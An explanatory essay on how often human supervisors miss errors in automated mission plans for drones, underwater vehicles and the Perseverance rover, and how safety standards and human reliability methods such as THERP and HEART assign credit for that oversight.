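# How reliably human supervisors catch errors in automated mission plans, and how safety arguments justify the assumed miss rate

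## The planner, the supervisor and the claim being made

A mission planner is software that turns a goal into a sequence of actions, routes or task assignments for one or more vehicles. Operators of drones, underwater vehicles and spacecraft use it when a mission involves more choices than a crew can work through in the time available, or when the vehicle is too far away to steer. In many designs, a human supervisor reviews the planner's output and can reject, change or stop it. The supervisor's safety role is to catch bad plans, meaning those that would create a hazard if the vehicle carried them out as proposed. The miss rate is the probability that the supervisor lets a plan through, given that it is bad.

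A safety argument is a structured case, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers who write one need a figure for the supervisor's miss rate. Credit is the risk reduction they attribute to a safeguard, so if they write that the supervisor will miss no more than one bad plan in a hundred, they are taking credit for the supervisor catching at least ninety-nine. Alexander, Herbert and Kelly, in *The Role of the Human in an Autonomous System*, describe a person who stands by to intervene as a "safety function", and point out that anyone who relies on this function has to argue that the person will perform it reliably. They think people who discuss autonomous systems often skip that argument, and they single out as a false panacea the assurance that the operator will prevent whatever hazard is under discussion.

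Whether one in a hundred is a reasonable figure depends first on what the supervisor is looking at, which varies considerably between kinds of vehicle.

### What planners take in and produce

*Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026), from the German Aerospace Center, describes an ambitious drone planner. A fighter pilot manages several uncrewed aircraft from the cockpit. The pilot sets objectives and priorities, and the planner gathers information and computes proposals for all the aircraft together. In the paper's worked scenario, eight drones are on their way to strike an airfield when a missile battery appears near the runway. The planner lowers the expected success rate of the current plan and offers two others, each with its own timetable and assignment of drones to targets. For every plan, the pilot sees a success percentage, a bar for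 compliance with the objectives, a bar for risk, and a row of icons that are grey when all is well and yellow or red when there is a problem. A map and a timeline give more detail.

The percentages and colours are the planning system's own estimates, which limits what the pilot can learn from them. If the system has no record of a second missile battery, a route past that battery will presumably appear in grey. Ernst and colleagues have not yet evaluated the design with fighter pilots, so nobody knows how often a pilot would notice the error in such a plan.

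The division of labour is different under water. Thieme and Utne's *A risk model for autonomous marine systems and operation* describes survey vehicles whose operators prepare the overall mission plan, for example to map a stretch of sea floor. The onboard software then adapts the path to the conditions. Direct control is difficult because radio hardly works below the surface and acoustic links carry little data, but the operators can still monitor the mission, change the plan or abort. Thieme and Utne note that the operators' original plan may be wrong, so the supervisor is sometimes checking for both a colleague's mistakes and the software's.

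The best-documented recent case is NASA's Perseverance rover, which has worked on Mars since 2021. Software already makes many of its smaller decisions. Its navigation system builds maps from stereo images and picks geometrically safe paths. According to *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026), this system has driven the rover for most of its journey. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) describes a scheduling program that since October 2023 has adjusted the timing of activities as the rover works. Before that, a ground team fixed the times in advance. Human drivers still chose the route by studying the terrain and setting waypoints, which are fixed locations, usually no more than 100 metres apart, where the rover takes up new instructions.

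Claude, an Anthropic language model that accepts images as well as text, chose most of the waypoints for two drives by the Perseverance rover, on 8 and 10 December 2025. *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which manages the rover for NASA, describes the planning. The model used high-resolution pictures from orbit and slope data from elevation models to identify bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and generated a continuous path with waypoints. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that the model wrote the commands in the rover's own markup language, built the path from ten-metre segments and revised it over several passes. The rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second.

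JPL's engineers ran the commands through a "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, and verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables before sending anything to Mars. A simulation used this way is a plan validator, software separate from the planner that tests a plan against stated rules or a model of the world. Published accounts differ on what the simulation tested. JPL says it was meant to ensure that the instructions were compatible with the flight software, while Anthropic describes a broader check that projected the rover's positions and predicted hazards along the route. The difference affects how much credit a safety argument can give the simulation, because commands can be compatible with the software and still drive the rover into sand.

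People also worked on the route, although JPL's summary describes a safe route made without the input of human route planners. NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI* explains that on 10 December the rover's drivers determined the first stretch themselves, using pictures the rover had taken of the ground ahead. The rover's self-driving software could choose paths only inside marked "keep-in zones". Anthropic reports that the engineers reviewed the model's plans and made minor changes. In one place, the drivers divided the route more precisely because ground-level images that the model had not seen gave a clearer view of sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor. This is the only correction that Anthropic describes in any detail. It is hard to say whether it counts as catching a bad plan, because Anthropic, which has an interest in the model's performance, does not say what would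 have happened to the rover on the original line.

### Approving, vetoing and monitoring

The engineers at JPL were approving a plan before it ran. A supervisor may instead have a fixed time to veto a plan that will otherwise start, or monitor a plan that is already running. The conditions for catching an error are quite different in these three jobs.

| Job | What the supervisor sees | Time available | What the supervisor can do | If the supervisor does nothing |
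|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before execution | The whole proposed plan, its supporting data, perhaps a simulation | Often hours or days, within the mission's schedule | Accept, edit, reject or ask for another plan | The plan does not start |
| Veto within a time limit | A new plan, usually in summary, and a countdown | Seconds or minutes | Reject, sometimes adjust | The plan starts |
| Monitoring during execution | Position, status and warnings as they arrive | Until the hazard, less any signal delay | Stop, redirect or take over | The plan continues |

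The last column affects the miss rate most. If an approver is called away, the mission is delayed, but if a supervisor with a veto is called away, she has in effect accepted whatever the planner proposed. Ernst and colleagues do not build a countdown into their cockpit, so the following example is invented. One operator watches six drones on a coastal survey. The wind shifts, the planner reroutes all six, and the new routes begin after thirty seconds unless she objects. If a phone call distracts her for those thirty seconds, a bad route counts as missed although she never formed an opinion about it.

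A long planning period does not necessarily mean a long review. *Innovative Development*, from the research organisation RAND, describes the test flights of Global Hawk, a large American surveillance drone, in 1999 and 2000. Planning one mission took weeks or months, and a plan could hold hundreds of waypoints. The staff worked on five or more such plans at a time.

Monitoring depends heavily on distance. Buntz (2026) reports in *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars* that a signal takes roughly 4 to 24 minutes to travel one way between Earth and Mars. Even if someone watched every picture as it came in, a command to stop would reach the rover between 8 and 48 minutes after the event that prompted it. NASA's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows a tool that lets drivers study, after a drive, why the rover took one path over the others it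 was considering, which may improve the next plan.

The supervisor of an uncrewed aircraft has more options, though planners may have chosen them long before the flight. A Global Hawk flies along waypoints that planners code weeks ahead. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the aircraft follows some of these automatically, while the pilot can select others by hand, such as a place to divert to.

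A single operator may do all three jobs in one afternoon. A miss rate measured in one job is not evidence about the other two unless there is a separate reason to think the conditions match.

### The steps of a successful catch

To stop a bad plan, the supervisor has to look at the part that is wrong, notice the sign of trouble, understand what it means, decide to reject the plan, and act in time. A failure at any of these steps lets the plan through, and accident records contain examples of failures at most of them.

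On 6 December 1999, a Global Hawk turned back early because of a temperature problem in its avionics bay, and traffic at Edwards Air Force Base forced it onto a secondary contingency plan. It landed without trouble, but then accelerated, turned right and ended up in the desert with its nose in the sand, because nobody had validated the taxi commands for that contingency. Aviation Week's *High taxi speed caused Global Hawk accident, board says* reports that the aircraft had been commanded to taxi at 155 knots. Liang (2000), in *Air Force*, reports that the accident board blamed a software glitch, whereas the RAND analysts call the accident a mission planning failure and add that the planning process failed to detect the problem. These accounts are compatible, since one concerns how the error got into the plan and the other how the people preparing the plan missed it. The case also shows that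 a plan can include contingency branches, so someone who carefully checks the intended route may have read only one branch of the plan.

A supervisor can look at a problem without noticing it. If JPL's drivers had reviewed the narrow corridor on Mars using only the orbital images the model had used, they might have looked straight at it without seeing clearly where the sand ripples began.

Failures of understanding are harder for an observer to spot, because the person may be attentive and busy. On 6 August 2021, a Global Hawk overshot a runway and crashed in a field 6.8 miles away. FlightGlobal's *USAF pins RQ-4B loss on crew error, control logic ignorance* attributes the crash to crew error and a misunderstanding of the aircraft's control logic. The crew had information about the aircraft but drew the wrong conclusions about what it would do.

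Someone may also recognise the danger and object, but be overruled. DarkStar, another uncrewed aircraft in the same American programme as Global Hawk, showed unexplained behaviour on its first flight in March 1996. Engineers recommended delaying the second flight, and their programme managers agreed. More senior people at the manufacturer and at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, overruled them, and the aircraft crashed just after take-off on that flight. In this case people, rather than an automated planner, decided that the aircraft should fly, but a supervisor under pressure to keep a schedule can be in the same position.

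Lateness also contributed to the 2021 crash, and a correct action taken too late counts as a miss. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *RQ-4 Pilot and Instructor Faulted in Crash that Destroyed $64 Million Drone* lists two further causes: a workstation had locked up, and another pilot failed to cut his station's control link to the aircraft promptly.

Because the steps come in sequence, moderate reliability at each one produces a poor overall result. Suppose, for illustration, that a supervisor succeeds at each of the five steps 95 per cent of the time, given success at the earlier steps. The probability of catching an error is then 0.95^5, or about 0.77, and the miss rate is about 23 per cent. For a miss rate of 1 per cent, the supervisor would have to succeed at each step about 99.8 per cent of the time.

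### Why the override rate is not the miss rate

Operators rarely know their miss rate, but they can usually calculate the override rate, the share of all plans that the supervisor rejects, from their logs. A low override rate does not show that the planner and the supervisor are both performing well. The reason involves both prevalence, which is the share of plans shown to the supervisor that are bad, and false rejections, which are rejections of sound plans.

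The prevalence of bad plans is different from the planner's failure rate. *OWLS* (2026) presents a rover navigation system built on vision-language models. One version reached its goal on 58 per cent of simulated Martian terrains, and all 42 failures were stalls or time-outs. A rover that stops short has failed at its task but was not necessarily in danger, so using 42 per cent as the prevalence of bad plans would be a mistake.

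Write *p* for prevalence, *M* for the miss rate and *F* for the probability that the supervisor rejects a plan, given that it is sound. The override rate *R* is then

*R* = *p*(1 − *M*) + (1 − *p*)*F*.

The first term is the catches and the second the false rejections. A log of overrides supplies *R* and leaves the other three unknown. Here are three invented crews, each of which reviewed 10,000 plans and rejected 100 of them:

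| Crew | Bad plans shown | Bad plans rejected | Sound plans rejected | Override rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 0 | 1% | 0% |
| B | 500 | 50 | 50 | 1% | 90% |
| C | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1% | 100% |

The logs of crew A and crew C look the same, even though crew A supervises flawlessly and crew C is useless. Crew B might be checking the planner less than the planner's actual reliability warrants, which is called automation complacency, and the override rate would not reveal it.

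Crew B also shows how the wrong denominator can make a human error probability look low. A human error probability is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities for error in a defined task. A supervisor can miss a bad plan only when there is one, so the crew's 500 bad plans were its opportunities for error. It let 450 of them through, so the human error probability that corresponds to the miss rate is 90 per cent. Dividing the 450 misses by all 10,000 plans instead gives 4.5 per cent, a figure that might pass in a safety argument.

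A record of uneventful missions does not show how many bad plans the supervisor accepted. If the avionics bay had stayed cool in December 1999, Global Hawk would probably have come home on its ordinary plan, and the log would have shown another accepted plan and a safe landing, with the faulty taxi commands still in the plan. To calculate a miss rate, somebody has to determine which accepted plans were bad without relying on the supervisor's verdict or the mission's outcome.

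Given an independent estimate of the prevalence of bad plans, *p*, the override rate, *R*, can show that the miss rate is high, but not that it is low. Catches cannot outnumber rejections, so the miss rate is at least 1 − *R*/*p*. If one plan in twenty is bad and the supervisor rejects one in a hundred, at least 80 per cent of the bad plans get through, even if every rejection is correct.

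## Where the miss rate enters the risk calculation

An operator who knows the miss rate still needs two other numbers to work out how many bad plans the vehicles will carry out: how many plans the supervisor reviews, and what share of those are bad. The calculation is

bad plans executed per year = plans per year × probability that a plan is bad × miss rate.

In symbols, *E* = *N* × *p* × *M*. Take an invented operator whose planner produces 10,000 plans a year, 2 per cent of them bad. The supervisor sees 200 bad plans a year, and the miss rate determines how many of them go ahead:

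| Miss rate | Bad plans executed per year |
|---|---|
| 25% | 50 |
| 10% | 20 |
| 5% | 10 |
| 1% | 2 |
| 0.5% | 1 |

A supervisor who catches 95 per cent of 200 bad plans a year still lets ten through. If the operator can accept only one, she must miss no more than one in 200, or 0.5 per cent. Even at that miss rate, more than one bad plan may be executed in a given year, because *E* is an average. If her misses are independent, the chance that at least one bad plan gets through in a given year is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63 per cent.

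Since the three terms multiply, the operator can also reach the target by improving the planner. If only 0.1 per cent of plans were bad, the supervisor would see ten bad plans a year and could miss one. This assumes her miss rate stays the same when bad plans become rare, which is doubtful.

The operator also needs evidence for *p*. Safety engineers on American military projects use fault trees, which are diagrams of the combinations of failures that lead to an accident. They traditionally set software's failure probability to one in these diagrams unless analysis supports a lower figure. If the hypothetical operator did this for the planner, all 10,000 plans would count as bad, and the supervisor could miss only one of them.

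The miss rate in the formula is an average over the bad plans that this planner produces. Suppose 150 of the 200 bad plans in an average year have an obvious fault, which the supervisor misses 1 per cent of the time, and 50 have a subtle one, which she misses 40 per cent of the time. She lets through 1.5 plans with obvious faults and 20 with subtle ones, so her miss rate is about 11 per cent. A test in which nine faults out of ten were obvious would have given a miss rate of about 5 per cent, and the operator would have expected about half as many executed bad plans. The gap grows if the supervisor tends to overlook the same things as the planner.

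An executed bad plan does not always cause an accident. For example, a drone on a route through restricted airspace may meet no other aircraft. To estimate the accident rate, the operator multiplies *E* by the probability that the hazard does harm. If one executed bad plan in fifty ended in a collision, a miss rate of 5 per cent would mean a collision every five years on average.

### The process industry's 0.1

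Engineers in chemical plants routinely do a similar calculation, called a layers of protection analysis. They estimate how often something will go wrong, such as a cooling failure, and multiply that frequency by each independent safeguard's probability of failing when needed. For a mission planner, the 200 bad plans a year would replace the cooling failures, and the supervisor's miss rate would be the failure probability of one safeguard.

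*The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (Wen, 2023) lists a typical failure probability of 0.1 for an operator's response to an alarm. The typical probability of an error by a trained person who is not under stress is 0.01, the same as for the failure of an automatic control loop. Neither human figure would be good enough for the invented operator, who would expect 20 executed bad plans a year at 0.1 and two at 0.01.

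Engineers normally assume the 0.1 miss rate only when the operator has a clear alarm that does not depend on the failed equipment, a simple written response, training in that response, and enough time to carry it out. If one of these is missing, a careful analyst assumes a higher miss rate or does not count the operator as a safeguard at all.

Plan review usually fails the first condition. An alarm alerts the operator to a problem and often shows where it is, so he can start at the third of the five steps of a successful catch, understanding what the sign means. A supervisor reviewing plans has to find the sign herself. In the running example, she receives 49 sound plans for every bad one, and the bad one may look no different on her screen. There is little reason to apply a figure for answering alarms to her.

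A miss rate of 0.1 might apply if a plan validator raised a warning. Suppose a validator flags 160 of 200 bad plans, and the supervisor wrongly dismisses one warning in ten and misses half of the 40 unflagged plans. Then 16 flagged plans and 20 unflagged ones go ahead, so the overall miss rate is 18 per cent. An engineer who used 0.1 for the supervisor would have accounted only for the flagged plans, which are easier to catch.

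A validator that blocks plans without waiting for the supervisor is a separate safeguard, so the engineer can multiply its miss rate by the supervisor's. If the validator stops 95 per cent of 200 bad plans and the supervisor catches nine in ten of the rest, the operator meets the target, since 200 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1. But the ten plans that get past the validator may well be harder for the supervisor to catch too.

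Wen criticises some analyses of this kind for treating human intervention too simply and not analysing human error. Human reliability handbooks give figures for more specific tasks and conditions.

### Control categories in MIL-STD-882E

Engineers on American military programmes can give a supervisor credit without stating a probability. Their main safety standard, the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012), describes the failure probability of a single software function as "difficult at best" to determine and rules out basing it on historical data. Engineers instead combine the severity of the possible accident with the software's degree of control over the hardware to get a criticality index. This index determines how much analysis and testing the software needs.

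| Control category | What the software does | Index if the accident could be catastrophic | Index if it could be critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware with no possibility of safe intervention | 1 | 1 |
| 2, semi-autonomous | Controls the hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene, or displays information on which an operator must act at once | 1 | 2 |
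| 3, redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, with redundant, independent protection against each hazard | 2 | 3 |
| 4, influential | Supplies safety-related information, but nobody has to act on it to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 |
| 5, no safety impact | Has no control over hazardous hardware and supplies no safety information | 5 | 5 |

An accident is catastrophic if it could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage or a loss of at least $10 million. At index 1, the programme must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and do in-depth safety testing. At index 2, it may skip the code analysis.

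A supervisor who approves plans before they run completes the planner's command, which meets one requirement of category 3. The Department of Defense also requires redundant, independent mechanisms for each hazardous condition, and one person with an accept button hardly meets that requirement. With a time-limited veto, the plan starts unless somebody stops it, which looks closer to category 2. For a catastrophic accident, categories 1 and 2 have the same index, so the veto would not reduce the amount of analysis the programme has to do.

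GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists a September 2023 revision as the current edition. The revision appears to keep the five categories, since a U.S. Air Force supplement refers to categories 1 to 5 in the revised standard.

Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021), in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, applied the categories to a fictional mission planner that uses machine learning to choose routes for two walking robots. The robots have to deliver hazardous packages to one person at the same moment, and delivery to the wrong person counts as catastrophic. If a machine-learning function has an index of 1, the developers have to analyse it down to the code, which the paper describes as likely impossible. Nagy and Sivapragasam therefore want developers to reduce the software's autonomy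 where they can, and to document whether a human in the loop, or conventional hardware or software, could provide checks. If the function reaches category 3, its index changes from 1 to 2 and the code analysis is no longer required.

This gives developers a strong reason to add a supervisor, regardless of how many errors she catches. None of the paper's six recommendations calls for measuring that number. In the running example, the planner could receive the same index whether its supervisor let through ten bad plans a year or fifty.

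A defender of the method can answer that the index is used only to set how thoroughly the software is examined. The Department of Defense states that the matrix is not an assessment of risk, and the department's general rules are stricter than the matrix. A programme must estimate how much it expects each measure to reduce risk, and later validate that the measure works. Procedures and training come last in the order of preferred remedies. Where an accident could be catastrophic or critical, a programme should avoid relying solely on procedures, training, signs and protective equipment. It cannot record a hazard as eliminated on the basis of training. An engineer who follows both these rules and the matrix will still need evidence about the supervisor, although the rules do not specify what kind.

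### Weights in marine risk models

For underwater vehicles, Thieme and Utne treat the operators' performance as one of several influences on how well people and vehicle work together. Their model is a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked boxes that each have a few possible states. A table for each box gives the probability of its states, given the states of the boxes that feed into it. Training, fatigue, workload and trust feed into the operators' performance, while software reliability and how well the vehicle interprets its surroundings feed into the performance of its autonomous functions. These two kinds of performance together determine the probability that the collaboration is "adequate" or "inadequate".

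The weights given to the operators and the autonomous functions depend on the vehicle's level of autonomy, on a scale from 1 to 10. At level 7, where Thieme and Utne place the vehicle in their case study, the operators have a weight of 0.35 and the autonomous functions 0.65. At level 10, the operators' weight falls to 0.05. Thieme and Utne assume that the weights change linearly between the extremes, and acknowledge that no comprehensive data exist from which to derive them.

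Adding weighted contributions gives quite different results from multiplying probabilities. In the network's tables, low performance on one side contributes a 90 per cent chance of inadequate collaboration, and high performance a 1 per cent chance. If the autonomous functions perform badly and the operators perform very well, the probability of inadequate collaboration at level 7 is 0.65 × 0.90 + 0.35 × 0.01, or about 59 per cent. In the formula for executed bad plans, a supervisor with a miss rate near zero stops almost all bad plans, however poor the planner is. The network may suit a mission in which good supervision cannot make up for a bad sensor, but it does not represent a person who can block a plan.

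The case study concerned a REMUS 100, a survey vehicle at a Norwegian university, and produced a 28.5 per cent probability of inadequate collaboration. This figure describes how well people and vehicle work together during a mission, and a mission can go badly without anyone approving a bad plan. Using 0.285 as the miss rate in the formula would therefore be a mistake, and would give 57 executed bad plans a year for the invented operator. The evidence behind the figure is also thin. Two operators supplied ratings after the laboratory had completed only 12 missions, and the researchers made assumptions for some inputs, such as the rate of false alarms, because they had no data. They also had no data to check the model's numerical output.

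Unlike the simple formula, the network includes trust, which can take the form of distrust, adequate trust or overreliance. Highly reliable automation pushes trust towards overreliance, which harms the operators' awareness of the situation as much as distrust does. If that is right, improving the planner can make the supervisor worse, so an engineer who lowers *p* should not assume that *M* will stay the same.

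### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft manufacturers also use a person's expected response to decide how serious a failure would be. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser at the tail when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. False sensor readings triggered it repeatedly on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The pilots were monitoring automation during execution, and Boeing's safety assessment relied on them to stop it, although MCAS was not a mission planner and they had no plan to approve.

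The US National Transportation Safety Board examined that assessment in its safety recommendations of September 2019. Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognise unintended stabiliser movement, counter it with the control column and trim, and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. Based on these assumptions, Boeing classified unintended MCAS operation in normal flight as "major", a less severe category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic".

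The classification matters because it determines how often the failure may occur. By the usual convention for large airliners, a major failure may happen up to about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a catastrophic one no more than about once in a billion. An engineer who moves a failure from catastrophic to major therefore allows it to happen about ten thousand times as often. When Boeing chose the class, it in effect assumed a pilot miss rate of zero, so the pilot's response would not have appeared as a number in the later calculations.

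Boeing had tested pilots in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the sensor fault that might cause the movement. On the accident flights, the same fault also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and made the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagree. The crews had to work out what was happening amid several simultaneous warnings. The Board found that their responses did not match Boeing's assumptions, and it recommended that safety assessments consider how all the alerts that accompany a failure affect how pilots recognise and respond to it.

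Another crew had met the same fault on the Indonesian aircraft the day before the crash, and landed safely after switching off the electric trim. This showed that pilots were able to catch the error, but Boeing had assumed that they would catch it. Three flights are far too few to estimate a miss rate. Boeing's evidence was weak because the simulator pilots faced an easier task than the crews did. Tests of supervisors can also be easier than the real task if each test plan contains only one clear fault. Carmakers face a related problem when they test whether drivers can control a vehicle after a failure.

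### Confirmation as a complete safeguard

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) make a bolder claim for the supervisor in *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue*. Their design uses a large language model (LLM) to turn an operator's spoken or drawn instructions into code for a team of drones. The operator sees a short summary of the plan, can open the model's reasoning and the code, and must confirm before anything runs. The software then passes the confirmed code directly to the drones, according to the paper, "thereby completely mitigating the risk of LLM-introduced errors during execution".

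This may be true on a narrow reading. If the drones run exactly the code that the operator confirmed, the language model cannot add a new error afterwards, but any error she missed will still run. The paper's conclusion claims more broadly that mandatory human validation "ensures operational safety and logical soundness", which would require a miss rate of zero.

The experiments do not support a miss rate of zero. Ten drone operators each attempted ten simulated disaster scenarios with each of four methods, which gave 100 trials per method. When the system executed the language model's first plan without confirmation, 62 missions succeeded. Operator feedback raised that number to 94, but six missions still failed.

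If about 38 of the first plans in each condition would have failed without review, and 6 still failed after it, the miss rate was roughly 16 per cent. At that rate, the hypothetical operator would execute about 32 bad plans a year. This estimate is crude and could easily be wrong in either direction. Half of the failures without review were collisions with wind zones, which appeared only after the first minute of a mission, so a plan could fail even if it contained no mistake that anyone could have found beforehand. Ji and colleagues do not explain why the six missions failed despite the feedback.

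The operators probably did not study the code for long. Missions took 463 seconds on average with feedback and 387 without, and the extra 76 seconds had to cover both the review and any replanning. The paper's workload figures are not reliable evidence that the operators had attention to spare, because its results table shows a lower score with feedback (28.3) than without (42.8), while the text describes a rise from 28.3 to 42.8.

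Ji and colleagues also report that the system replanned successfully in 97 per cent of the cases that operators flagged. This is encouraging, but they do not report how many bad plans operators confirmed without objection.

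## Taking a miss rate from human reliability handbooks

An engineer can estimate a supervisor's miss rate without testing her by looking up the error probability for a similar task in a handbook and adjusting it for her working conditions. Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), trace the practice to studies of human error in aircraft weapons systems in the 1950s. Two long-established methods are the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which builds the estimate from small steps, and the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which treats the task as a whole.

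### THERP and its table for checkers

*Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) sets out THERP for the NRC. *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983) describes how to apply it. The analyst visits the plant, walks or talks through the task with the people who do it, and breaks it into steps. The analyst then draws a branching tree of the ways each step can succeed or fail, and gives each failure a nominal human error probability from the handbook's tables. After adjusting these values for local conditions such as stress, and for dependence between errors, the analyst calculates the probability that the whole task fails, taking into account any chance that somebody will notice and correct an error.

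A supervisor who reviews plans is a chance of this last kind. Swain and Guttmann's 1980 draft has a table for people who check someone else's work:

| Kind of check | Probability of missing the error | Uncertainty bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Routine, without written materials | 0.20 | 0.10 to 0.9 |
| Routine, with a checklist or written procedure | 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.5 |
| One-off, such as a supervisor checking a novice | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.10 |
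| Hands-on, with special measurements | 0.01 | 0.005 to 0.5 |

The last upper bound is probably a misprint for 0.05, since the draft gives a range of 0.005 to 0.05 for several other errors with a central value of 0.01. Figures for a real safety argument should come from the final edition of 1983.

On these estimates, checkers miss fewer errors when they take a more active part in the check. Swain and Guttmann's explanation is that a checker who trusts the other person's work expects it to be right, and so may overlook an error in plain view. A request for a one-off check breaks the routine and makes the checker more alert. A checker who takes her own measurements does almost the same job as the person she is checking, and should be nearly as reliable.

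The table applies only where the checker can observe the state of affairs directly, without interpreting anything, and it assumes that the check takes place. Swain and Guttmann give separate estimates for whether it does. They put the probability that someone will fail to use a checklist properly at 0.5, where proper use means completing each step and ticking it off before starting the next. Some reviewers of the draft thought this was too optimistic.

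Swain and Guttmann describe an assembly plant that shows why the second restriction matters. The written procedure required an inspector to look up the correct torque for a bolt in his own documents, then watch the meter over the assembler's shoulder. They would expect a check like this to catch nine wrong settings in ten. In practice, the inspector asked the assembler what the torque should be. The assembler then tightened the bolt while looking back at the inspector instead of at the meter, until the inspector said it was fine. An analyst who assumed that the inspector would catch nine errors in ten would have underestimated the probability of an undetected error by a factor of ten.

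### HEART's multipliers

Jerry Williams, a British ergonomist, introduced HEART in the mid-1980s as a quicker method. The analyst chooses the closest match from a short list of generic tasks, each with a nominal error probability. He then picks the error-producing conditions that apply, such as time pressure or inexperience. Each condition has a maximum multiplier, and the analyst judges how much of that maximum effect is present. The formula is

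*P* = *G* × [(*E*₁ − 1)*A*₁ + 1] × [(*E*₂ − 1)*A*₂ + 1] × …

Here *P* is the estimated error probability, *G* is the value for the generic task, each *E* is the maximum multiplier for a condition, and each *A* is the analyst's judgement, from 0 to 1, of how strongly that condition applies. For example, a shortage of time to detect and correct errors has a maximum multiplier of 11. An analyst who thinks a tenth of the full effect applies sets *A* at 0.1, which gives a factor of (11 − 1) × 0.1 + 1 = 2, while setting *A* at 1 gives the full 11.

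The formula is simple enough to work out on paper, but the *A* values have no defined scale. An *A* of 0.1 for shortage of time does not correspond to anything in the supervisor's working day, so two analysts who agree about the facts can easily choose different numbers.

### One plan review, eight estimates

Suppose a supervisor has five minutes and a checklist to review a drone's survey route before take-off. One leg crosses restricted airspace, and her map shows both the route and the boundary. What is the probability that she approves the plan?

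An analyst using THERP could treat the supervisor's review as a routine check with a checklist, which has a miss probability of 0.10. If he doubts that she will use the checklist properly more than half the time, he can use 0.20, the value for checks without written materials, for the other half, and get 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15. If she also has several other drones to look after, he could raise the estimate to 0.30, because the final edition of the handbook doubles the error probability for experienced people who do step-by-step work under a heavy task load. But if she measures each leg's distance from the boundary with an on-screen tool, he could argue that the check is hands-on and put the miss probability at 0.01.

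With HEART, the analyst has to decide whether a plan review is a routine, highly practised, rapid task that needs little skill, for which Williams gives 0.02, or a complex task that needs a high level of comprehension and skill, for which he gives 0.16. Suppose that time is somewhat short and that the fault is hard to pick out from the rest of the map. Williams describes the second condition as a low signal-to-noise ratio and gives it a maximum multiplier of 10. The table shows the resulting miss rates if the analyst sets *A* at 0.1 or at 0.2 for both conditions, and how many bad plans would go ahead if the supervisor saw 200 a year, as in the running example.

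| Method and choices | Estimated miss rate | Bad plans executed per year |
|---|---|---|
| THERP, hands-on check | 0.01 | 2 |
| THERP, routine check with checklist | 0.10 | 20 |
| THERP, checklist used properly half the time | 0.15 | 30 |
| THERP, the same under heavy task load | 0.30 | 60 |
| HEART, routine task, *A* = 0.1 | 0.076 | 15 |
| HEART, routine task, *A* = 0.2 | 0.168 | 34 |
| HEART, complex task, *A* = 0.1 | 0.608 | 122 |
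| HEART, complex task, *A* = 0.2 | 1 (formula gives 1.34) | 200 |

An experienced analyst would probably reject the last row, because it is implausible that a supervisor would never catch an error. The analyst might also reject the first, because a distance measured on the planner's own map is hardly an independent measurement. The remaining estimates still differ by a factor of eight. The operator in the running example could accept a miss rate of 0.5 per cent, and even the lowest estimate is twice that.

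Other methods are just as sensitive. Kelly and Boring's course includes worksheets for SPAR-H, a simplified method that American nuclear regulators use. The analyst starts with an error probability of 0.01 for a diagnosis and multiplies it by a factor for each of eight conditions. If he rates the time as barely adequate (10), the display as poor (10) and the task as moderately complex (2), the product is 2, which cannot be a probability. SPAR-H has a correction for cases with three or more unfavourable conditions:

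*P* = *NC* / [*N*(*C* − 1) + 1],

where *N* is the starting value and *C* is the product of the factors. With *N* = 0.01 and *C* = 200, the estimate is 0.67. An analyst who thought that the time, the display and the task were all ordinary would leave it at 0.01. The correction keeps the answer below one, but it cannot settle whether five minutes is barely adequate.

### Where the numbers came from

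Swain and Guttmann acknowledge that they had no objective data on how often checkers in nuclear plants miss errors, so they extrapolated from studies of factory inspectors and their own experience in weapons production. The value of 0.10 for a routine check comes from WASH-1400, an earlier reactor safety study. They kept it because they had found no data to justify changing it, then halved it for one-off checks and doubled it for checks without written materials. Three of the four values in the table therefore come from a single estimate.

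That estimate is optimistic, since a miss rate of 0.10 matches the best result in the factory studies, where inspectors missed between 10 and 70 per cent of the defects. Swain and Guttmann use it because, they argue, checkers in nuclear plants are less passive than assembly-line inspectors and usually know exactly what they are looking for. This is plausible for someone confirming that a valve is open. It is less convincing for plan review, because the inspectors did worst when defects were rare, when they took no active part in the work, and when each item could have several kinds of defect. A supervisor who looks through finished plans for anything that might be hazardous has at least two of these disadvantages, and usually all three. Her miss rate could be closer to 70 per cent than to 10 per cent.

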